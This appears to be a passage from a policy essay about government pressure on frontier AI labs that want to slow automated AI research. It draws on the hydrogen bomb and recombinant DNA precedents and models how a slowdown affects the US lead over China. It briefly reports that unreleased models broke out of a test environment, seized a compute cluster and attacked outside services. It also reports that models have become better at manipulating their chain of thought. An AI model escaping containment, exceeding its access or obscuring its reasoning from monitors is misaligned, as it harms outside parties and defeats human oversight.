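# National-security pressure on AI labs that want to slow down

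## Background: automated AI research and the contest with China

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with several labs in China. During 2026 the American labs handed a growing share of their own research to AI systems, and some of their leaders began to argue that the work might have to slow down so that people could still understand and direct it. Whether to slow down is partly a matter for governments, because many officials in Washington see AI as a contest with China that the United States is leading but could fall behind in.

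Suppose a US lab requires its researchers to check each step its AI systems take, including which experiments they run, how they interpret the results, and whether they start the next training run. A Chinese lab of about the same ability has no such rule and lets its systems work through the night. After some months, the Chinese lab may well have the better model. The US government could leave the cautious lab alone, help it (for instance, by holding its American competitors to the same rule), or overrule it and make it go faster.

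### Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building new models, so that they design, train and test their own successors. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, sorted this work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analyzing the results, and communicating them. It scored each task from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. According to a summary by Envisioning, a technology-foresight firm, 0 means that AI adds nothing and 5 means that it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At the scores in between, AI assists, collaborates, or leads the task while a person supervises.

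If automation goes far enough, each AI system builds a better one with little or no human work. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro, described the full version as a system that could design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and added that Anthropic was "not there yet". Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the June essay was describing a loop with no humans in it, while Amodei meant that AI systems were already speeding up the development of the next ones. People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are sometimes only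 using the term for different stages of the same process.

OpenAI aims to have what it calls an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 is more than 60%.

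### How far the labs had gone by late 2026

OpenAI had a nearer goal for September 2026, an "automated research intern", and announced that month that it had reached it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.)

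Anthropic has reported similar evidence. It said that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the second figure overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model may be better evidence. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. The best model in May 2025 achieved roughly a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

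That test has a fixed goal and a fixed score. In another project, the agents had more freedom to investigate an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

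In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which lists three measures the company wants the public to follow: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. On the first measure, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

Most of this evidence comes from the companies it describes, and outsiders can check only part of it. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers cannot fully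 check that judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

It is also uncertain how much this automation speeds up progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend in capability, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably not accelerate as fast as its counts of code and experiments, because the tasks that agents cannot do come to fill researchers' time. We can say with some confidence that agents do a large part of the hands-on work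 at two leading labs and that people there still make most of the choices.

### What human direction involves

Human direction means that people, not AI systems, choose the research aims, judge the results and approve the next step. OpenAI says its staff still set the priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Anthropic's customers divide the work in the same way. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of roughly 400,000 sessions, found that in a typical session the person mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how.

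All of this takes time, and some of it would stay slow even with more staff. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. One of OpenAI's main tools for interpreting them is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this tool less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and partly because they have become better at manipulating their chain of thought.

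Anthropic's agents already produce code faster than people can read it, so human code review has become a bottleneck. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which making a share *p* of a job *s* times faster makes the whole job only 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that a round of research takes ten days, with eight for writing code and running experiments and two for people to read the results and approve the next round. A rival that skips the human part finishes in eight days, so it completes 1.25 rounds for each one of the careful lab's. If agents at both labs then do the eight days' work ten times faster, the careful lab needs 2.8 days per round and the rival 0.8, so the rival completes 3.5 rounds for each one of the careful lab's. Human review still takes two days, but it puts the careful lab further behind because the rest of the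 work is faster.

In practice, a careful lab would lose less ground than this calculation suggests. Experiments need computer chips, and an agent cannot speed up a training run that is waiting for them. People also still improve the work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had steered a session off course, and asked its models for a better next step. By April 2026, its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better in only about 20% of cases.

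AI agents still needed human direction in 2026, so a lab that removed its human researchers would probably have done worse research. Agents may eventually stop needing that help. Human direction will then add little to the results, and safety will be the only reason to keep it. That is also when a government worried about China will have the most reason to object to it.

According to IFP, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic warns of a slower danger, that small faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next, until nobody understands the models well enough to correct them. Because of worries like these, the labs are calling for "pacing", which means slowing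 the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### What a cautious lab can hold back

"Slowing down" can refer to different decisions. A lab can hold back its research or training runs, delay the release of a finished model, or restrict how the model is used. A government may tolerate one of these decisions and oppose another.

Holding back research means limiting what the agents may investigate, or how far they may go before a person reviews their work. This restraint affects recursive self-improvement most directly, and it would be hard for outsiders to see because it happens inside the company.

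Training is easier to define. A lab can decline to start a large run, or stop one. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while some other research continued. But limiting work on one model can shift computing power to others. In August the company tightened security rules on its Astra model, and within a week the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the total hardly changed. Promises about training can also weaken under political pressure. Anthropic had once pledged to halt development if conditions became dangerous. In June 2026 Quartz, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the company had since backed away from this pledge and had attributed the change to a regulatory climate that put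 national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

Withholding a finished model from customers need not slow a lab's research, because the lab can still use the model internally to develop its successor. IFP says a widening gap between the models a lab uses internally and those available to everyone else is a danger in itself, because it concentrates power in the company.

Permitted uses are the terms on which customers, including armed forces, may use a model that is already available. Forbidding a military use does not slow a lab's research. If a government overrules the ban, that is evidence of how officials treat a supplier that refuses a request, but only indirect evidence of how they would treat a lab that wanted to train its next model more slowly.

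### The US bodies that matter to a lab

No single American agency is in charge of frontier labs. IFP recommends that the White House give each agency a clear role, and its proposals for preparing for automated AI research span more than a dozen offices. Five institutions matter most for this topic.

- The White House sets policy by executive order. The president can also invoke the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets him put government orders first and direct industry for national defense.
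- The Commerce Department can restrict whom a lab may serve abroad, through export controls, which its Bureau of Industry and Security administers. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and which IFP would like Congress to fund with at least $84 million a year.
- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, is a large customer. It can cancel a lab's contracts, or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that can bar it from defense work.
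- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It does not regulate labs, but it can warn them about spies and hackers, and it can tell the president how far foreign rivals have come.
- Congress can pass laws that require caution or forbid it, and it controls the other four's budgets. It could also change antitrust law, which matters because competing labs that agree to slow down together may be breaking it. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

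## What it means for a state to tolerate, press or override a lab

A government tolerates a lab's slowdown if it neither punishes nor prevents the slowdown, even if it disapproves. It supports the slowdown if it also helps, for instance by giving the lab legal protection to coordinate with its competitors or by holding those competitors to the same limits. It overrides the lab if it replaces the lab's safety decision with its own, whether by threat, by legal order or by taking over the lab.

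A government can also press a lab, which means trying to change the lab's mind while leaving it to make the decision. Some kinds of pressure are much harder to resist than others. From mild to severe, the steps run roughly as follows:

1. **Urging.** Officials tell the lab, in private or in public, that it should go faster.
2. **Refusing help.** The lab asks for something that would make caution cheaper, such as a rule that binds its competitors, and the government declines.
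3. **Offering contracts or computing power.** The government rewards labs that keep up the pace. A cautious lab keeps what it has but falls further behind the labs that accept.
4. **Retaliating.** The government takes away something the lab already has, such as its contracts or its access to foreign customers.
5. **Ordering by law.** The lab must do certain work or hand over a model, or face penalties.
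6. **Taking over.** The government acquires ownership or effective control, and the lab's managers no longer decide.

A government can take the first three steps and still be tolerant, since a lab that ignores them loses nothing it had. Tolerance ends with retaliation, and the last two steps are overrides. Retaliation can be either pressure or an override, depending on how severe it is. A company with many private customers could lose a Pentagon contract and keep working slowly. But if the penalty would ruin the company, it has no real choice, and the threat works as an override even if the government never issues an order.

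Tolerance is also hard to observe. A lab that expects retaliation may never propose a slowdown, and to outsiders it will look just like a lab that never wanted one. A long period without clashes is therefore weak evidence that a government would let a lab slow down.

### One lab's slowdown and a joint one

Suppose three American labs are eight, seven and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If the leading lab stops developing new models for six months while everyone else continues at the same speed, the country's lead, measured by its best lab, falls from eight months to seven. If all three American labs stop for six months, the lead falls to two. An official who cares only about the lead could accept a pause by the leading lab without much worry but fight hard against a pause by all three.

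Antitrust law widens this difference, because a lab can usually slow down alone without permission, while a joint slowdown probably needs the government to act. A government that does nothing therefore obstructs a joint slowdown even as it tolerates one by a single lab, so its tolerance is of very little use to a lab that will hold back only if its competitors do the same.

If the Chinese lab stopped for the same six months, the lead would stay at eight months, and the official would have much less reason to object. But the official would need a way to check that the Chinese lab had stopped. American officials faced a similar problem in 1949.

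### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and ended the American monopoly. A group of physicists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen and might be a thousand times as powerful. One of them, Lewis Strauss, sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program. On October 5 he proposed an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs.

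The Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built those first bombs. Eight of the nine members met on October 29 and 30, and none would endorse a crash program. The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected partly on technical grounds, because nobody could tell whether a design would work without building and testing it, although the members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. It also objected on moral grounds, because a working bomb's power would be limited only by what a plane or ship could carry, and using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians. Six members wrote that it should never be produced.

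They had also considered that the Soviets might build one anyway. They answered that an American program would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super. They also hoped American restraint would set an example. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

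The committee wanted to hold back one weapon, not the whole nuclear program. In the same report, it called for more work on tactical atomic weapons and supported research on "boosters", which use a little fusion to strengthen a fission bomb. A frontier lab might similarly hold back one kind of research and continue the rest.

The Commission split three to two against going ahead. In November its chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman its memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, which assumed that the Soviets knew the basic ideas and could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans. Gordon Dean, who dissented, objected that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". Yet even he and Strauss, the other dissenter, recommended approaching Moscow in secret first, and building the bomb only if that failed or seemed unlikely to work soon.

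Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books that Truman had largely made up his mind before they reported. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in a paper to Truman that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building the weapon, and that it would be intolerable for the Soviets alone to have it. On January 31, 1950, the three men met Truman for seven minutes and recommended going ahead, which Lilienthal had accepted with regret. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, saw everyone nod, and said "we have no choice."

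Truman's public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said only that the Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman (1950) told the Commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. A secret order for an all-out effort followed in March. In July, Truman (1950) asked Congress for another $260 million for the Commission's plants.

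### Would waiting have been dangerous?

The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, a ten-megaton device called Mike, in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion nine months later, and Strauss concluded that Truman had acted just in time. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he asked what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored its example.

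In York's worst plausible case, the Americans start their crash program only after the Soviet test of August 1953, and the Soviets test a multimegaton bomb in November 1955, as they really did. York estimated that the Americans would still have had one of their own between September 1955 and April 1956. They would have started with better computers than in 1950 and with results from the booster research. He argued that a gap of a few months would not have mattered much, because it usually takes several years to turn a tested prototype into a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. It also had many more fission bombs, including a 500-kiloton design about as powerful as the Soviet device of 1953.

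York thought a longer Soviet delay, until 1957 or 1958, was more likely, because there would have been no Mike test to show that a better design existed. He also thought there was some chance, well below 50%, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to do without the weapon.

Soviet records released later partly support him. German Goncharov, a physicist from the Soviet weapons program, reported in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that Soviet theorists had been studying the problem since 1946, so they did not get the idea from Truman. But within four days of his announcement, the committee in charge was discussing how to advance the work. After Mike, the head of the project demanded that his scientists make every effort. After another large American test in March 1954, the scientists concluded that an effective design must exist, and they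 found it within weeks. American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviets, but it could well have slowed them.

York also suggested that the Soviets might have learned something from Mike's fallout. Hirsch and Mathews developed this idea in a 1990 article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), arguing that the debris may have revealed the essential secret. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, found no sign in the Soviet documents that the scientists had any insight into American designs. They also took the 1953 bomb more seriously than York had. It was a usable weapon, and by August 1955 the Soviets had a larger version ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. York's date of 1957 or 1958 therefore looks optimistic. This evidence weakens his worst case less, because that case already assumes a Soviet superbomb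 in 1955.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument but rejects it as political advice. He argues that if the United States had unilaterally stayed out of the race and the Soviets had then appeared to break through, no president could have avoided severe political damage. I think this reply matters more for AI than the dispute over dates, because it means a government may refuse to wait even when waiting is fairly safe.

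Bundy thought Truman had an option besides racing or abstaining. The United States could have proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which each side could have checked from outside the other's territory. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea, but nobody developed it or put it to the president, partly because of secrecy. The scientists kept quiet about their advice, as the government had told them to, while the bomb's supporters lobbied hard. It is unclear whether Stalin would have accepted a ban. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that he had once believed an approach to Stalin in 1945 could have led to cooperation, but that he no longer did.

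### The pause on recombinant DNA

The second case began with scientists who stopped their own work. In the early 1970s, American biologists learned to splice together genes from different organisms and grow them in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

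The letter had no legal force, but researchers generally respected it. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk. A few experiments remained off limits.

The US government did not try to stop the pause. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, set up the advisory committee that the letter had asked for. In June 1976 the agency issued safety rules that its grant holders had to follow. The government had moved from tolerance to support, because a careful laboratory no longer had to worry that another grant holder would ignore the precautions. The rules did not bind private companies, but many chose to follow them.

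Meanwhile the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons program. In 1972 it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Over the next two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research but secretly developed weapons, partly by using the new genetics. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected in 1989.

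The pause probably gave the Soviets little. It lasted about seven months for most experiments, and the United States had no biological weapons program to delay because President Nixon had ended it in 1969. But Washington also did not believe it was in a race. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can tolerate a slowdown when it sees no rival to fear, but weak evidence of what Washington would have done if it had known about Biopreparat.

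### How far the cases resemble a private AI lab

The government owned the nuclear weapons program in 1949, so when Truman rejected his own experts' advice he was not, strictly speaking, overriding a lab. Universities did most of the DNA research, but much of their money came from the government, which could attach conditions to it. A frontier lab has private owners and mostly private customers, so to make it go faster, a government has to persuade it, pay it, threaten it or find a legal power to use against it. A state project modeled on the original Manhattan Project would bring AI closer to the situation of 1949.

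The people involved also differed in how easily they could refuse. American physicists could decline to work on the hydrogen bomb, and the Commission warned Truman that an all-out program would need scientists' support. But enough of them were willing that those who objected could not stop it. Opposition could also be risky. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after hearings in which his advice against the bomb was one of the charges. In the Soviet Union, according to Holloway's interview, scientists could decline to join the bomb project, but objecting in public was dangerous. The biologists of 1974 gave up only some experiments for a while, and their competitors were doing the same. An AI lab that stops has to answer to investors and pay for expensive computers, and its researchers can take what they know to a competitor.

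In 1949 American officials knew about the Soviet atomic bomb but could only assume, correctly as it turned out, that the Soviets were also working on a hydrogen bomb. In 1974 the scientists and officials who dealt with recombinant DNA were not aware of a Soviet program, though one existed. Governments today can learn more about Chinese AI, because Chinese labs release models that anyone can test, but they know much less about what the labs have not released or how far the labs have automated their research.

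Speed is another difference, and it weakens York's argument for AI. York could treat a few months as unimportant because turning a new bomb design into an arsenal took years. A lab can run many copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, and can set them to work on developing the next model. A government could therefore agree with York about the hydrogen bomb and still refuse to let an AI lab fall a few months behind.

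## The argument that a nation cannot afford a cautious lab

A government that fears losing even a few months has a motive to overrule a lab that slows down. To justify doing so, it needs five premises:

1. The first nation to automate AI research gains a lasting advantage.
2. The rival nation is close behind and will not stop.
3. A slowdown at home gives up the lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the added risk of an AI that escapes human control.
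5. The government can in fact make a lab go faster.

Few people defend all five premises. Amodei and Anthropic have argued for the first two at length, although they also want labs to be able to slow down. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", has argued for something close to the third. People defend the fourth and fifth much less, though the conclusion depends on them just as much.

### Whether being first lasts

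In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says recursive self-improvement may let the leader pull further ahead until nobody can catch up. He calls this a "runaway advantage" and wants to make sure that no authoritarian country reaches recursive self-improvement first. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, adds computing power as a reason an early lead might last, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to get better results from each chip.

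A lead that stays the same in months can still become a runaway advantage in capability. Suppose a Chinese lab follows the same path as an American one, eight months later. If capability doubles every eight months, the American model is always twice as capable. If automated research then cuts the doubling time to one month, the same eight-month lead eventually makes the American model 256 times as capable. These figures are only illustrative, since capability has no natural unit, but the widening gap is why an official might tolerate a short delay today and fear the same delay later.

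Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This result fits the labs' own evidence fairly well, since the most impressive speedups came on tasks with a fixed score. It is less reassuring about the future, because such a test can go out of date with the next model.

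Their other objection would apply even if the loop had already started. They argue that how fast AI transforms a society depends more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how capable the models are. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. A nation with the best models could therefore gain little from a six-month lead if its hospitals, factories and ministries need five years to adopt them.

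Some of the people who most want the United States to stay ahead partly agree. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, warned a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the country could sprint ahead at the frontier and still lose the "marathon" if companies and agencies adopted AI too slowly. He noted that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, and that its manufacturing and defense industries were more than twice the size of America's. Anthropic's paper concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of the constraints on their industry, so their goals may differ somewhat from those of American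 labs.

The best reply is that some uses of AI need very little adoption. Anthropic says a state could deploy a new capability for targeting or for finding software flaws within weeks. Its Mythos Preview model, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find such flaws and chain them into an attack by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing would have been the first to use it. AI research needs even less adoption, since the lab that builds the model is also its first user. The adoption objection is therefore strong for the economy as a whole but weak for hacking and AI research, which probably worry security officials most.

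A critic can also accept that the first premise might be true and still object to acting on it. Paul Triolo's 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that the first country to reach human-level AI will gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Triolo thinks this belief fuels the race. If Washington or Beijing believed the other was about to win, it might attack data centers, and Beijing might move against Taiwan, where a single company makes the most advanced American chips. Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, also dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

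### How far ahead the United States is

Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and warned that overregulation could hand it to China, Moriarty (2026) reported on June 8 in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Anthropic had said in May that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution also estimated the lead at six to nine months, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

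Later that month, the American lead may have been growing. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. He attributed the change to Washington and the American labs acting at the same time against distillation, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

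These are informed judgments, so a difference of two or three months between them means little. A more formal method is to count the months between an American model first reaching some score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. But this method leaves out unreleased models, and it can understate the gap if the Chinese lab has trained its model to do well on the test.

The gap in computing power is easier to measure, because satellites can photograph data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's study of one of the largest AI sites in China, in Inner Mongolia. The researchers used the type, size and number of cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that, how much power the computers inside could use. The total was 286 megawatts across four buildings, one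 of them not yet running. They then inferred which chips the buildings held from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which is still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

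The gap between two sites can differ from the gap between their countries, which Wang puts at a ratio of about seven to one. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, a component of every advanced AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's whole usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

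But Chinese labs also get computing power from foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, says these services are giving China the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. Estimates based only on Huawei's output therefore understate China's computing power.

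China is less than a year behind the United States despite having a seventh of the computing power. Anthropic credits the Chinese labs with world-class talent, but says they have stayed close mainly through smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation, for which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, because it competes with these labs and would benefit from tighter rules against them. If Anthropic is right, the size of the American lead depends partly on how well the United States protects its chips and models, and partly on how fast American labs work.

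The paper makes this point with two imagined versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets the equivalent of a 2028 model only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese companies and agencies adopt them quickly, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. The scenarios illustrate a policy that Anthropic favors and are not forecasts with probabilities. Anthropic argues that a lead matters because a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

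Part of the second premise is that the rival will not stop. In his January essay, Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. By September he was calling for international cooperation on pacing, so he evidently did not think the problem was hopeless. AI's value alone does not settle whether Beijing would restrain its own labs, because that depends on Chinese politics.

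The point about enforcement is also open to challenge. Large training runs need large data centers, and Epoch AI estimated what was inside one in Inner Mongolia without visiting it. However, the high end of its estimate is about four times the low end, and a photograph of a cooling tower cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Satellites could help enforce a limit on the number of chips but would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on research.

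### What a slowdown costs

The third premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *L* be the lead in months, *T* the length of the slowdown in months, and *r* the lab's speed during the slowdown relative to the rival's. While the rival makes *T* months of progress, the lab makes only *rT*, so

remaining lead = *L* − (1 − *r*)*T*.

A lab that is eight months ahead of its rival and works at half the rival's speed for a year loses six months of its lead and has two left. At that pace, the rival would catch up 16 months after the slowdown began. If the lab stopped completely, the rival would catch up in eight months.

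The nation loses less if it has a second American lab that starts two months behind the first and six months ahead of the Chinese lab, and advances as fast as the Chinese lab all year. The second lab overtakes the cautious one after four months and ends the year still six months ahead of the Chinese lab. The nation has then lost two months of its lead, instead of the six it would have lost with the cautious lab alone. However long the cautious lab slows down, and even if it closes, the nation cannot lose more than the two months that separated the American labs at the start.

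The third premise therefore holds if the labs slow down together, but it is mostly false if only one does, unless that lab is far ahead of the others. For the same reason, a lab that slows down alone may lose its position to a less careful competitor, and its restraint would then do little for safety.

Compounding progress makes each month of lead matter more, though the formula still holds as long as both labs follow the same path and differ only in speed. If capability doubles every month, shrinking the lead from eight months to two cuts the American advantage from 256-fold to fourfold. A lab that slows down early, while progress is still gradual, faces the same loss because it enters the fast period with a shorter lead.

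Compounding can also reduce *r* without any new decision by the lab. In the earlier example, where staff review each round of research, the lab fell from 80% of its rival's speed to about 29% once agents sped up the rest of the work. If rounds of research are a fair measure of progress, a year of human review sets the lab back 2.4 months at the higher speed and about 8.6 months at the lower one, which is more than the eight-month lead. A government that tolerated the review rule at first might come to see it as a threat, even though the lab had not changed it.

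But *r* also depends on the rival's speed, so a government can protect the lead by slowing the rival. Amodei proposed this in January. By denying China chips and the machines that make them, the democracies would gain a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. If export controls held Chinese labs to two-thirds of the normal American speed, an American lab working at half its normal speed would lose three months of its lead in a year instead of six, and one working at two-thirds of its normal speed would lose nothing. Amodei expected only a "slight moderation" from this, and complained that American policymakers had largely rejected it.

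An agreement with China would have the same effect, since *r* stays at 1 if both sides slow down equally. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published in September 2026, argues that Washington needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint if it is considering pausing or pacing its own labs. Sacks's warning about overregulation leaves out both possibilities, and applies best to a government that restrains its own companies but does nothing to restrain foreign ones.

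The formula may also exaggerate the loss, because it treats the rival's speed as independent of what the leader does. If Chinese labs learn as much from American models as Anthropic claims, they will have less to learn from when American labs slow down. The Soviet physicists who worked harder after each American test are a partial precedent. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be for AI, and it would shrink as Chinese labs became better at doing their own research.

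Theft could erase a lab's lead however fast the lab works. If spies copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, the rival has the model that day. A lab that races ahead with poor security may only be building a better model for the rival. Suppose a lab has an eight-month lead and could remove the risk of theft by spending two months on security. It would then have a certain lead of six months. If the chance of losing the whole lead to theft would otherwise have been more than one in four, the delay gives the lab a longer lead on average, and a government worried about competition from China should want the lab to slow down.

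However, stealing a model would not make the two countries equal, because the thief would still have fewer chips. It could run fewer copies of the model and do less research with them, and it would have to steal the next model too. Anthropic's emphasis on computing power makes the most sense in this case, since a rival can copy a model much more easily than a hundred thousand chips.

### Losing to a rival and losing control

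Amodei writes that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states, but he does not say that one danger always outweighs the other. The fourth premise is that one does, at least for the choice a government faces when a lab wants to slow down. Anthropic comes fairly close to this premise when it calls the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. Franzen (2026) makes a similar ranking in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, without tying it to China. He worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

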